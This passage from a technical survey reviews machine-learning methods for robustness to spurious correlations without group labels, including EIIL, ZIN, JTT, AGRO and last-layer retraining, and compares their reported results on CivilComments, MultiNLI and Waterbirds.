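Surprisingly, the tuning selected a constant classifier as the reference model, as they report in an appendix. This model called every comment non-toxic, so it was wrong about all the toxic comments and right about all the others. The two inferred environments were therefore the two classes, and EIIL reduced to Group DRO with toxicity labels as groups. The gain of 5.4 points came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without any information about identities. It resembles the improvement that Koh and colleagues obtained by sampling the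 two classes equally.

The result therefore supports class balancing, but it is weak evidence about whether a classifier's mistakes can reveal an identity cue. The search also covered reference models that had learned something, and none of them led to better worst-group accuracy on the validation data. One likely reason is that the cue is weak. Most comments about Black people are harmless, so a classifier relying on the mention alone would do badly, and ERM strongly favors learning insults and other hostile wording too. Many of the classifier's mistakes will then be unrelated to identity.

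### When the reference model learns the right feature

Colored MNIST allows a controlled test of this dependence, because researchers can choose whether color or shape is more useful to the reference model. They normally flip 25% of the labels at random, so shape agrees with the recorded label in 75% of the pooled training images. Color agrees in 85%, so ERM prefers color. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels and compared EIIL with ERM and with IRM trained on the original environments.

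| Share of labels flipped | Result for EIIL on the reversed test data |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | As good as IRM or better |
| 10% to 20% | Worse than IRM, better than ERM |
| Below 10% | Fails, while ERM does well |

When few labels are flipped, shape predicts the label better than color, so the reference model learns shape and its mistakes are mainly the images with flipped labels. Splitting the data by these mistakes makes shape look unstable and color comparatively stable, which pushes the invariant learner toward discarding shape, the feature it should keep. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the failure came from the reference model, not the later steps.

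A reference model may also change what it relies on during training. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a cue for the type of bird, EIIL worked best with a reference model trained for one pass through the data. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn the background first, and that a model's mistakes are therefore less informative after longer training. EIIL with the briefly trained model reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM.

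Without group labels, it is hard to tell when to stop training the reference model. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2022) repeated the Waterbirds comparison with validation data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. EIIL's accuracy on waterbirds in front of land was 68.6%, compared with 72.8% for ERM. EIIL's validation accuracy was higher with a reference model trained for 500 steps (95.8%) than with one trained for 100 steps (94.7%), but the 100-step model led to better accuracy on the hardest test group.

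### Why the data alone cannot identify the cue

A better search over splits cannot remove this dependence on assumptions. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled examples and labels are not enough to tell a stable feature from a spurious one. An example shows why, using rates from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023).

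Suppose two features, A and B, each point to one of two equally common labels. A might be hostile wording and B the mention of an identity. In the first case, A is stable and disagrees with the label in 20% of examples in both environments, while B disagrees in 10% of examples in one environment and 30% in the other. In the second case, A and B swap roles. The features' errors are independent given the label, and the environments are equally large.

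| | Both agree with the label | Only A disagrees | Only B disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable, environment 1 | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| A stable, environment 2 | 56% | 14% | 24% | 6% |
| B stable, environment 1 | 72% | 8% | 18% | 2% |
| B stable, environment 2 | 56% | 24% | 14% | 6% |
| Pooled, in either case | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

When the environments are labelled, the stable feature is easy to find because its error rate doesn't change between them. After pooling, both features disagree with the label in 20% of examples, and every combination of features and label is equally frequent in both cases. A learning algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore behave the same way in both. If the cue disagrees with the label in 90% of test examples, a classifier that relies on A is right 80% of the time in the first case, where A is the stable feature,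 and 10% of the time in the second, where A is the cue. More pooled data would not help, because its distribution is the same in both cases.

This can happen even when the features are not equally strong. Lin and colleagues give an example with two processes. The first, as in Colored MNIST, has a stable feature that agrees with the label in 75% of examples and a cue that agrees in 80% and 90% in two environments. The second has a stable feature that agrees in 85% and a cue that agrees in 80% and 70%. When the environments are pooled, both processes have one feature that agrees in 75% of examples and one that agrees in 85%, but the 85% feature is the cue in the first process and the stable feature in the second. Their theorem shows that for any distribution produced by a process of this kind, another process with a different set of stable features produces the same distribution.

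To test this consequence, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a version of Colored MNIST that follows the second process, so color is the stable feature and shape is the spurious cue. In the test sets of both datasets, the spurious cue agrees with the label in only 10% of images.

| Method | Colored MNIST (shape is stable) | MCOLOR (color is stable) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
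| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded color in both cases and ERM used it in both, so EIIL was right only in the first case and ERM only in the second. Only IRM, which was given the environments, did well in both.

### Auxiliary information that restores identifiability

Lin and colleagues show that extra information about each example, such as the date a comment was posted or the place a photograph was taken, can remove the ambiguity. Their method, also named ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns each example to environments using only this auxiliary variable, *Z*. As in EIIL, the method trains the function to find environments in which the current classifier looks least invariant. But two examples with the same *Z* must get the same assignment, whatever their labels.

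They state two conditions in terms of entropy. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about the label *Y* that remains after one knows the feature *X*. Let *X*_v stand for the stable features and *X*_s for any one spurious feature. The first condition is that, for every possible ρ,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

Someone who already knows the stable features must learn nothing more about the label from the environment. Otherwise some split would make a stable feature look unstable. The second condition is that, for each spurious feature, at least one ρ satisfies

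$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0$$

The auxiliary information must therefore be able to reveal that the cue's relation to the label changes. Under some technical assumptions, including a suitable penalty strength, the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the stable features. They are also necessary for this method, because ZIN may drop a stable feature if the first fails and may keep a cue if the second fails.

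Suppose that in the earlier example A is stable and *Z* reveals the environment. Knowing A alone leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label, and learning the environment as well changes nothing. Knowing B alone also leaves 0.722 bits in the pooled data. But B leaves 0.469 bits in one environment and 0.881 in the other, or 0.675 on average, so learning the environment removes 0.047 bits. This small difference identifies B as the cue. If *Z* were a coin toss, learning it would not reduce the uncertainty left by either feature, and the two would remain indistinguishable.

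Neither the label nor a direct cause or effect of it can serve as *Z*, because each carries information about the label beyond what the stable features provide. A comment's date might serve if the link between identity mentions and toxicity changes over time. It would fail the first condition if the annotators' standard for toxicity also changed, since the same wording would then get different labels on different dates. Checking this requires knowing how the data were produced, which can't be determined from the data alone.

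Lin and colleagues ran no experiments on text. One of their tests was to recognize smiling in photographs where gender was a cue, and *Z* consisted of other annotated attributes such as eyeglasses. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM, 50.5% for EIIL and 67.3% for ZIN with seven attributes. With only one attribute, ZIN scored 47.6%, the same as ERM. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which is arguably an effect of smiling and would then violate their rule. In a test on satellite data, accuracy was 66.1% with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate measurements. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate's direct relation to the type of land cover being predicted.

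### What EIIL assumes instead

EIIL has no auxiliary variable, so it chooses between the two explanations of the data by assuming that the reference model relies on the cue. It therefore treats whatever feature that model uses as spurious.

The assumption is necessary because EIIL can assign each example to an environment separately, using the example's label. It can therefore make any imperfect feature, whether hostile wording or an identity mention, look completely unstable by putting the examples where the feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Lin and colleagues accordingly list such assignments among those that violate their first condition. The frozen reference model limits which feature EIIL makes look unstable, but this limit is correct only if ERM happened to learn the spurious cue.

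In the example where features A and B each disagree with the label 20% of the time, ERM gives them equal weight because they are equally predictive. Its confident mistakes are the 4% of examples in which both features are wrong. When the features conflict, the model's score is zero, and these examples contribute nothing to EIIL's objective. The resulting split treats A and B alike.

In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, EIIL's success depends on which feature is stronger. The stable feature agrees with the label equally often throughout a time period, while the cue agrees in 99.9% of examples in the first half and less often in the second. ZIN uses time as *Z*. The table, ordered by ERM's result, gives the worst accuracy over four test environments.

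| Cue agrees with the label, on average | Stable feature agrees | ERM | EIIL | ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% |

EIIL performs better in the settings where ERM performs worse. It does the most harm in the one setting where the stable feature is the stronger predictor, and it helps most where ERM relies heavily on the cue. ZIN stays within about a point of IRM with the true environments in every row. In practice, nobody can tell from the training data which row applies. In CivilComments and MultiNLI, however, ERM gets most examples right and has learned much that is relevant to the task, so those data are unlikely to resemble the bottom row.

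Chen and colleagues assume that the same feature, either the stable one or the cue, is more strongly related to the label in every environment, so ERM need not prefer the cue. This excludes the example with error rates of 20% for one feature and 10% and 30% for the other, because the cue there is stronger in one environment and weaker in the other. They say the assumption also resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but that is doubtful. Color is the stronger feature in every environment of both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, so both satisfy the assumption, and their pooled data are still identical. The theorem for their method, GALA, includes a further condition on how the training data are split, and any identification in such cases would have to depend on that condition.

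### Later methods tested on text

Huang and colleagues designed a method called EDNIL to depend less on the reference model. It trains a network with several output layers, or heads, on shared features, and each head represents one environment. An example belongs mainly to the head that predicts its label best. If head *e* has loss ℓ_e on the example, its probability of belonging to environment *e* is

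$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp(-\ell_e / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(-\ell_k / \tau)}$$

where the constant τ controls how sharp the assignment is. Training then makes each head better on its own examples and worse on the others, so the heads come to represent different relations between features and labels. A second network learns by IRM on these environments, and the two networks take turns updating.

Two further terms constrain the environments. One keeps label proportions similar across them, because otherwise the method can put each class in its own environment, as EIIL in effect did on CivilComments. When Huang and colleagues removed this term in a census-data experiment, accuracy on the reversed test data fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the level of ERM. The other term favours environments in which the second network has equal losses, so that a feature that network has already identified as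 stable does not define the split. Without this term, accuracy was 72.5%.

They tested the method on 100,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. To find pairs affected by wording cues, they trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was confident and correct on 67% of the pairs, confident and wrong on 16%, and uncertain on the other 17%. The main classifiers were DistilBERT models that read both sentences and were tuned without group labels.

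| Method | Cue points to the right label | Cue is unclear | Cue points to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.7% | 74.6% | 52.6% |
| EIIL | 95.0% | 74.2% | 51.7% |
| EDNIL | 94.2% | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| IRM with environments based on the cue | 92.3% | 74.0% | 56.9% |

EIIL did not improve accuracy where the cue misleads, possibly because many pairs in its error environment were difficult for other reasons. Pairs with a misleading cue account for only about half of ERM's test errors, and if the same held for the training data, they would make up only about half of that environment. EDNIL gained 1.9 points over ERM, with standard deviations of about one point for each. Even IRM with environments built from the hypothesis-only classifier gained only 4.3 points. Inferring the environments better could therefore have added little here, since IRM itself removed only a small part of the reliance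 on the cue.

EDNIL learns from the same pooled examples and labels as EIIL, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too. Huang and colleagues assume that a particular process generates the environments, features and labels, and they acknowledge that data from a different process may contain biases their network cannot capture.

There is even less evidence from text for GALA. Like EIIL, GALA splits examples by whether a first model is right, but it then looks for the part that each example shares with examples of the same label on the other side of the split. Chen and colleagues developed it for graphs, and their only test derived from text used film-review sentences converted into graphs. The training graphs had more connections per word than the test graphs, but the shift involved no known spurious wording. GALA scored 83.6%, EIIL 82.5% and ERM 81.5%, with standard deviations between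 0.7 and 1.5 points.

The most recent method returns to CivilComments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, published in August 2026, infer environments from the network they are training and so need no separate reference model. They first train BERT for five passes through the data. For each class they compute a prototype μ, the average direction of its examples in the network's representation φ. The margin of an example with label *y* is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other one:

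$$s(x, y) = \cos(\varphi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\varphi(x), \mu_{\text{other}})$$

A low margin means a comment resembles the opposite class. ProME puts the half of the comments with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other. It then continues training with the IRM penalty and the V-REx penalty on differences in loss. Finally, it freezes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each using validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

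ProME still depends on the network learning the cue first. If it does not, the low-margin half will contain comments that are difficult for other reasons. Splitting at the median also limits the contrast between the environments. If 5% of the training examples contradict the cue, they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half, whereas EIIL's ideal split would put them in a separate environment.

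Wang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on the 16 CivilComments groups, averaged over three runs. XRM, which infers groups without using group labels even for tuning, had the highest earlier score in their comparison, at 72.2%. They list 67.0% for EIIL and 70.1% for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which also refits the last layer on validation data with group labels. They took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and did not rerun those methods under the same conditions.

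Their controlled comparisons suggest that the inferred environments contributed little to the final score. In a shorter experiment on CivilComments, several versions of the first training stage differed by 9.98 points in worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted and by only 0.34 afterwards. The details they give for Waterbirds show the same pattern.

| First stage on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | After refitting |
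|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no invariance penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by the margins of a separate frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The penalties and the choice of split affected the network's original predictions, but refitting the last layer largely erased the differences. After the refit, a network trained without any invariance penalty was as accurate as the full method, within the variation between runs. Splitting by loss, which is close to EIIL's split by mistakes, did at least as well as splitting by the new margins. The refit alone cannot explain ProME's 8.6-point lead over DFR on CivilComments, since DFR does the same kind of refit. Differences in how the networks were trained and selected may explain it, but testing this would require running both methods on the same networks.

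## Training again on the examples the first model got wrong

EIIL uses a first model's mistakes to split the data into environments. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published the same year, is simpler. It keeps the training data together and gives the misclassified examples more weight in a second round of ordinary training.

### How Just Train Twice works

The first stage trains a classifier by ERM for a small number of passes, *T*, and collects the error set *E*, the training examples it misclassifies. The training has to be short because a large network will eventually get every training example right and leave *E* empty. The second stage trains a new classifier *f* from the start, minimizing

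$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f(x), y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f(x), y)$$

In practice, each pass includes λ_up copies of every example in *E* and one copy of every other example. Setting λ_up to 1 gives ERM. The method relies on networks learning an easy cue early, so that a briefly trained model's mistakes are concentrated among examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

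Liu and colleagues trained BERT with JTT and four other methods and tuned all five by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. CVaR training and Learning from Failure, explained below, also use losses instead of group labels.

| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.4% | 67.9% | 92.6% | 57.4% |
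| CVaR training | 82.0% | 68.0% | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 80.8% | 70.2% | 92.5% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 78.6% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

JTT closed about half of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO on MultiNLI, and 95% of it on CivilComments. It also lowered average accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.8 points, more than Group DRO did.

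The results depend heavily on tuning. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes and dropped when it trained for fewer or more. For the two text datasets, Liu and colleagues tried one or two passes and upweighting factors of 4, 5 and 6. Tuning selected the largest values, two passes and a factor of 6, on both datasets, so the best settings may lie outside the range they tried. When Wu and colleagues tuned JTT without group labels, its worst-group accuracy fell to 64.4% on MultiNLI and 61.5% on CivilComments, though ERM tuned the same way did worse, at 60.4% and 51.6%.

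### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which examples JTT had upweighted. For MultiNLI, they report how over-represented each group was in the error set. The last column below is an estimate based on their figures, which imply that the first model misclassified about 30% of the training pairs.

| Group | Frequency in the error set relative to the training data | Share the first model got wrong |
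|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with negation | 2.2 times | 67% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 times | 41% |
| Entailment, with negation | 1.14 times | 34% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 times | 32% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 times | 22% |
| Contradiction, with negation | 0.19 times | 6% |

The first model's errors reflect its use of the negation cue, so repeating them six times weakens the cue's link to contradiction. Among pairs with a listed negation word, contradictions make up 76% of the original data but only about 53% of the weight in the second stage. However, about 96% of the errors contain no listed negation word, so most of the extra weight goes to pairs that are difficult for other reasons. Neutral pairs with negation rise only from 1.0% to 1.7% of the total weight.

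The error set for CivilComments, by contrast, included 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians, the group on which ERM did worst, but also nearly as large a share of the toxic comments about every other identity. It included at most about 1% of the non-toxic comments about any identity. The figures imply that the set made up 11.3% of the training data, almost the same as the share of comments that are toxic. The first model had classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, much like the constant classifier that Creager and colleagues' tuning selected for EIIL.

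On CivilComments, JTT mostly balanced the classes. With an upweighting factor of 6, toxic comments carry about 42% of the weight in the second stage. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 69.3%, almost the same as the 69.2% that Koh and colleagues obtained by sampling the two classes equally. Liu and colleagues themselves note that balancing the labels does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

An experiment on Waterbirds suggests that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the individual examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced every error with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

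### When the first model makes few mistakes

A better first model can make JTT less useful. Suppose the first model misclassifies only 3% of the CivilComments training data, or about 8,000 comments. Even if all of them are toxic, weighting them 6 times as heavily raises the toxic share of the total weight to only 23%. With longer training, the errors may nearly disappear. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on these comments for 20 passes and reached a training loss of roughly 0.001.

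Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a weak first model. They allowed the two stages to have different optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's parameters. On both text datasets, tuning led them to use plain stochastic gradient descent for the first stage and AdamW, the usual choice for BERT, for the second. Plain gradient descent at their low learning rate probably changed BERT very little in two passes, which would explain why the first model hardly ever predicted toxicity. They needed group-labelled validation data to choose these optimizers, because selecting for average accuracy would have favoured a better first model.

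Another solution is to measure errors on examples the model has not trained on. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, split the training data into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and recorded its predictions on the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every training example a prediction from a model that could not have memorized it. The errors then reflect how well the model generalizes, though some still come from examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to the cue.

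### Other ways to use the loss

Training on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) recalculates which examples to emphasize at every step. For *n* examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, it minimizes

$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

The maximum is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least that fraction of the data can have a higher average loss, so the method protects such groups even when nobody has identified them. But tuning selected α = 0.5 on both text datasets, and the worst groups make up about 1% of the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

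The constant recalculation may also explain why CVaR training gained so little. On MultiNLI, it gave the worst group less and less weight as training went on. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of JTT on Waterbirds that updated the error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes and 77.1% with one every 10. They cannot fully explain why a fixed set works better.

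Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains two networks side by side and makes the first rely on easy patterns. If *p* is the probability that the first network assigns to the recorded label, its loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by *p* to the power *q*. The first network therefore learns mostly from examples it already predicts well, which strengthens whatever pattern it learned first. The second network gives each example the weight

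$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D}$$

where *L*_B and *L*_D are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks on that example. An example that only the first network finds hard gets a weight close to 1. On CivilComments, tuning selected *q* = 0.00001, which makes the multiplier almost exactly 1. In effect, the first network trained with the ordinary loss, so the deliberate bias played no part in the result.

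Lahoti and colleagues introduced adversarially reweighted learning in 2020. In this method, a second network learns to give more weight to training examples on which the classifier's loss is high, and the classifier is trained to reduce the weighted loss. Paranjape and colleagues point out that the method weights individual examples without forming groups, so researchers have no groups to inspect for a common cause of error.

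### Mislabelled examples

An example with a wrong label also has a high loss under a good classifier, which predicts the correct label instead of the recorded one. Such examples can outnumber the minority group. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments belong to a minority group on which the cue misleads, and that all 100 are labelled correctly, but annotators mislabelled 495 of the other 9,900. The table gives the probability that each of two models assigns to the recorded label. The first model relies partly on the cue, and the second is a better classifier that has not memorized the wrong labels.

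| Comments | Number | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 100 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mislabelled | 495 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| All others | 9,405 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

JTT's error set contains 595 comments, 83% of them mislabelled. The next table shows how each method would divide the training weight, with a factor of 6 for JTT and α = 0.05 for CVaR training. Here, CVaR training uses the first model's losses, and Learning from Failure compares the two models.

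| Method | Minority group | Mislabelled | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| JTT | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| CVaR training | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Learning from Failure | 5% | 16% | 79% |

CVaR training does worst because the mislabelled comments have the highest losses, 3.9 compared with 1.6 for the minority group, and nearly fill the 500 places. JTT raises the minority group's share almost fivefold, but raises the share of wrong labels by about the same factor. Learning from Failure does somewhat better because the second model also has a high loss on mislabelled comments, which lowers their weight. If the second model memorizes those comments and assigns their recorded labels a probability of 0.90, their share rises to 23%, as with JTT.

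The effect of labeling errors on adversarially reweighted learning depends on whether its weighting network can recognize the mislabeled examples. A small network has difficulty singling out errors that share no pattern. But if annotators often mislabel text in a particular dialect, the network can learn to recognize that dialect and put more weight on the wrong labels.

Measuring early in training may help separate images that contradict a cue from mislabelled ones. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to find the first kind with self-influence, a standard tool for detecting wrong labels. It estimates how much the loss on a training example would change if the model had trained without that example. Applied directly, the tool performed poorly. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the images it selected contradicted the cue. Jung and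 colleagues explain that a seagull photographed in a desert still looks like a seagull, so a trained model can partly recognize it from the other seagulls, which it can't do for a mislabelled image. Detection improved when they measured self-influence after only five passes through the training data, before the model had learned much about the birds themselves.

Measuring errors early in training helps find examples that contradict the cue, but an early model that relies on the cue will also misclassify most of the mislabelled examples, so its errors include both kinds without distinguishing them. Liu and colleagues did not vary the rate of wrong labels in their text experiments, so it is uncertain how quickly JTT's gains shrink as label noise increases. The problem is most serious for toxicity data, where annotators often disagree and may label harmless dialect as toxic.

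### Balancing the classes instead

If much of JTT's gain on CivilComments comes from balancing the classes, a researcher could balance them directly and skip the first model. In *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2022), Idrissi and colleagues argued that balancing classes or groups often does about as well as more complex methods. Of the two, only balancing groups requires group labels.

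LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways to balance classes. Subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size. Upsampling draws from both classes equally often, so it repeats examples from the smaller class. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class. Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective on average, but subsetting behaves very differently in practice.

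On CivilComments, which has almost eight non-toxic comments for every toxic one, upsampling and upweighting helped at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the network trains repeatedly on the same few toxic comments. Stopping early seems to prevent the collapse, but without group labels it is hard to know when to stop. They note that Idrissi and colleagues had good results with upsampling after extensive tuning on such labels.

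Subsetting avoids the repetition but can remove rare examples that the classifier needs. In Waterbirds, only 184 of the 3,682 landbirds appear over water. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy falls. CivilComments does not have this problem because the larger class includes more than 90,000 non-toxic comments that mention an identity.

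LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They discarded non-toxic comments until there were three for each toxic one, then sampled both classes equally. BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, better than with any of the three methods alone. Choosing the ratio by accuracy on the worse of the two classes led to the same setting, so the result required no group labels. This accuracy is not directly comparable with JTT's 69.3% because LaBonte and colleagues merged the eight identities into one attribute, which gave four groups instead of 16 and can hide a low score on a single identity.

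These findings also bear on JTT's assumption that worst-group accuracy improves as ERM training continues, which would make a briefly trained model's errors a reasonable guide to the worst group. An earlier study found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments instead fell during training. LaBonte and colleagues traced the fall to that study's use of upsampling and concluded that JTT's assumption may hold only with suitable class balancing.

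MultiNLI is a better test of whether the errors themselves are informative. Its three classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing. Sagawa and colleagues found that sampling its six groups equally did not help either. JTT's 4.7-point gain there must come from which examples it emphasizes within each class, although Liu and colleagues do not report variation between runs.

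### Searching for harder groups

AGRO replaces the fixed error set with groups that change during training. A small network, the grouper, gives each training example a probability of belonging to each of several groups. Its inputs are the example's label, the held-out predictions described above, and representations of the text before and after fine-tuning. Training alternates between updating the classifier to reduce the loss on the worst groups, as in Group DRO, and updating the grouper to make that loss as large as possible. If the group assignments start out random, the grouper can end up putting every example in the same group, which reduces the method to ERM. The grouper therefore starts from clusters of examples with similar representations and errors.

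Paranjape and colleagues tested AGRO with DeBERTa, a later model than BERT, and used group labels to tune only Group DRO. The version of EIIL they compared with AGRO used the classes as groups on both text datasets.

| Method | MultiNLI, average | Contradictions with negation | CivilComments, average | Toxic, Black | Toxic, LGBTQ | Toxic, other religions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.0% | 75.8% | 92.9% | 58.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
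| JTT | 79.6% | 71.9% | 73.9% | 40.7% | 43.6% | 34.0% |
| Classes as groups | 86.4% | 76.1% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| AGRO | 85.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Group DRO | 84.8% | 84.2% | 82.0% | 71.7% | 83.8% | 82.1% |

JTT did worse than ERM on every group in the table. Its average of 73.9% on CivilComments implies that it also misclassified roughly a fifth of the non-toxic comments, so it was worse on both classes. This suggests that the error set was uninformative or the settings were poor. Wu and colleagues found that JTT did better than ERM even without group labels for tuning, so its reliability in this setting remains uncertain.

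AGRO's gains are hard to interpret. On MultiNLI, Paranjape and colleagues treat contradictions with negation as the worst group, but there the cue points to the right label, and BERT did best on that group in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On CivilComments, all three groups contain only toxic comments, so a classifier can improve on them just by flagging more comments. Using the two classes as groups beat AGRO on all three, but average accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

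The grouper found patterns that people could recognize. Annotators saw four examples from a group and chose which of two further examples belonged with them. They were right 70.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their edits to the examples suggested two possible cues in MultiNLI: words such as "only" and "solely" in neutral pairs, and antonyms in contradictions. Across seven other inference test sets, AGRO's accuracy averaged about 1.2 points higher than ERM's. On HANS, which tests the word-overlap shortcut, it was 1.5 points lower.

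Wu and colleagues' Q-Diversity also learns its groups during training. One network labels each example as majority or minority, guided by the losses of a second network that learns to classify the texts. As in EDNIL, a penalty keeps the class proportions similar in both groups. To add variety to the minority group, the method also creates new training points by blending a minority example with another, including their labels, and giving the minority example more weight.

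Wu and colleagues first tested Q-Diversity on film reviews in which they had added the word "so" to 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. Worst-group accuracy was 2.2% for ERM, 35.0% for JTT and 68.2% for Q-Diversity. On real text, without group labels for training or tuning, Q-Diversity reached 77.7% on MultiNLI and 73.5% on CivilComments, compared with the 76.6% and 69.1% that Wu and colleagues list for Group DRO with true group labels. Sagawa and colleagues reported 77.7% for Group DRO on MultiNLI, the same as Q-Diversity, but matching that figure without group labels would still be a strong result.

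Like EIIL and EDNIL, AGRO and Q-Diversity use only the pooled texts and labels, so the impossibility result in *ZIN* applies to them too.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (June 2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, keep the inferred groups as part of the classifier. Their method splits each class into an easy branch, for examples the network gets right, and a hard branch, for examples it gets wrong. Each branch has its own output layer, and the splitting can repeat. The branch chosen for a new example shows which inferred group the example resembles. All five of their benchmarks contain images, and they leave language to future work.

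Their theory gives a condition for such splits to work. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples, and the first model's prediction follows the cue except in a fraction ε of cases. The share of its errors that contradict the cue is then

$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon)(1 - \rho)}{\varepsilon \rho + (1 - \varepsilon)(1 - \rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%, although such examples make up only 5% of the data. In the CivilComments training data, ρ is only about 0.62 if the cue is the mention of any identity, so a first model is unlikely to follow the cue as closely.

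## Group labels written by a language model, with last-layer retraining

Groups inferred from a first model's mistakes often have little to do with the cue. A word list, such as the list of negation words used for MultiNLI, avoids this problem, but someone has to think of the cue and write the list. In *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava had a language model propose suspected cues and write each one as a short piece of code. Running the code on the training data assigns each example to a group. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups with several training methods, including deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps a trained network and refits only its last layer.

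### Why refitting the last layer can be enough

For each label, the last layer of a classifier such as BERT computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. A network that relies on a spurious cue may still compute the features the task requires but give them too little weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence of this in Waterbirds. A network trained on photographs whose background matched the type of bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the same birds appeared on plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. A network trained with backgrounds that always matched scored 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94% on the grey ones.

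A small example shows how a refit can use such features. Suppose a network computes two features, each pointing to one of two equally common labels. The core feature agrees with the label in 85% of training examples and the cue agrees in 95%, and their errors are independent given the label. The best last layer weights each feature by its log odds of being right:

$$w_{\text{core}} = \ln \frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73, \qquad w_{\text{cue}} = \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

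The classifier follows the cue whenever the cue and the core feature conflict, so it is wrong on every example where the cue disagrees with the label. We can then refit the last layer on equal numbers of examples from the four groups formed by cue and label. The cue agrees with the label in half of these examples, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the core feature keeps its weight of 1.73. Accuracy is now 85% in every group, although the features haven't changed.

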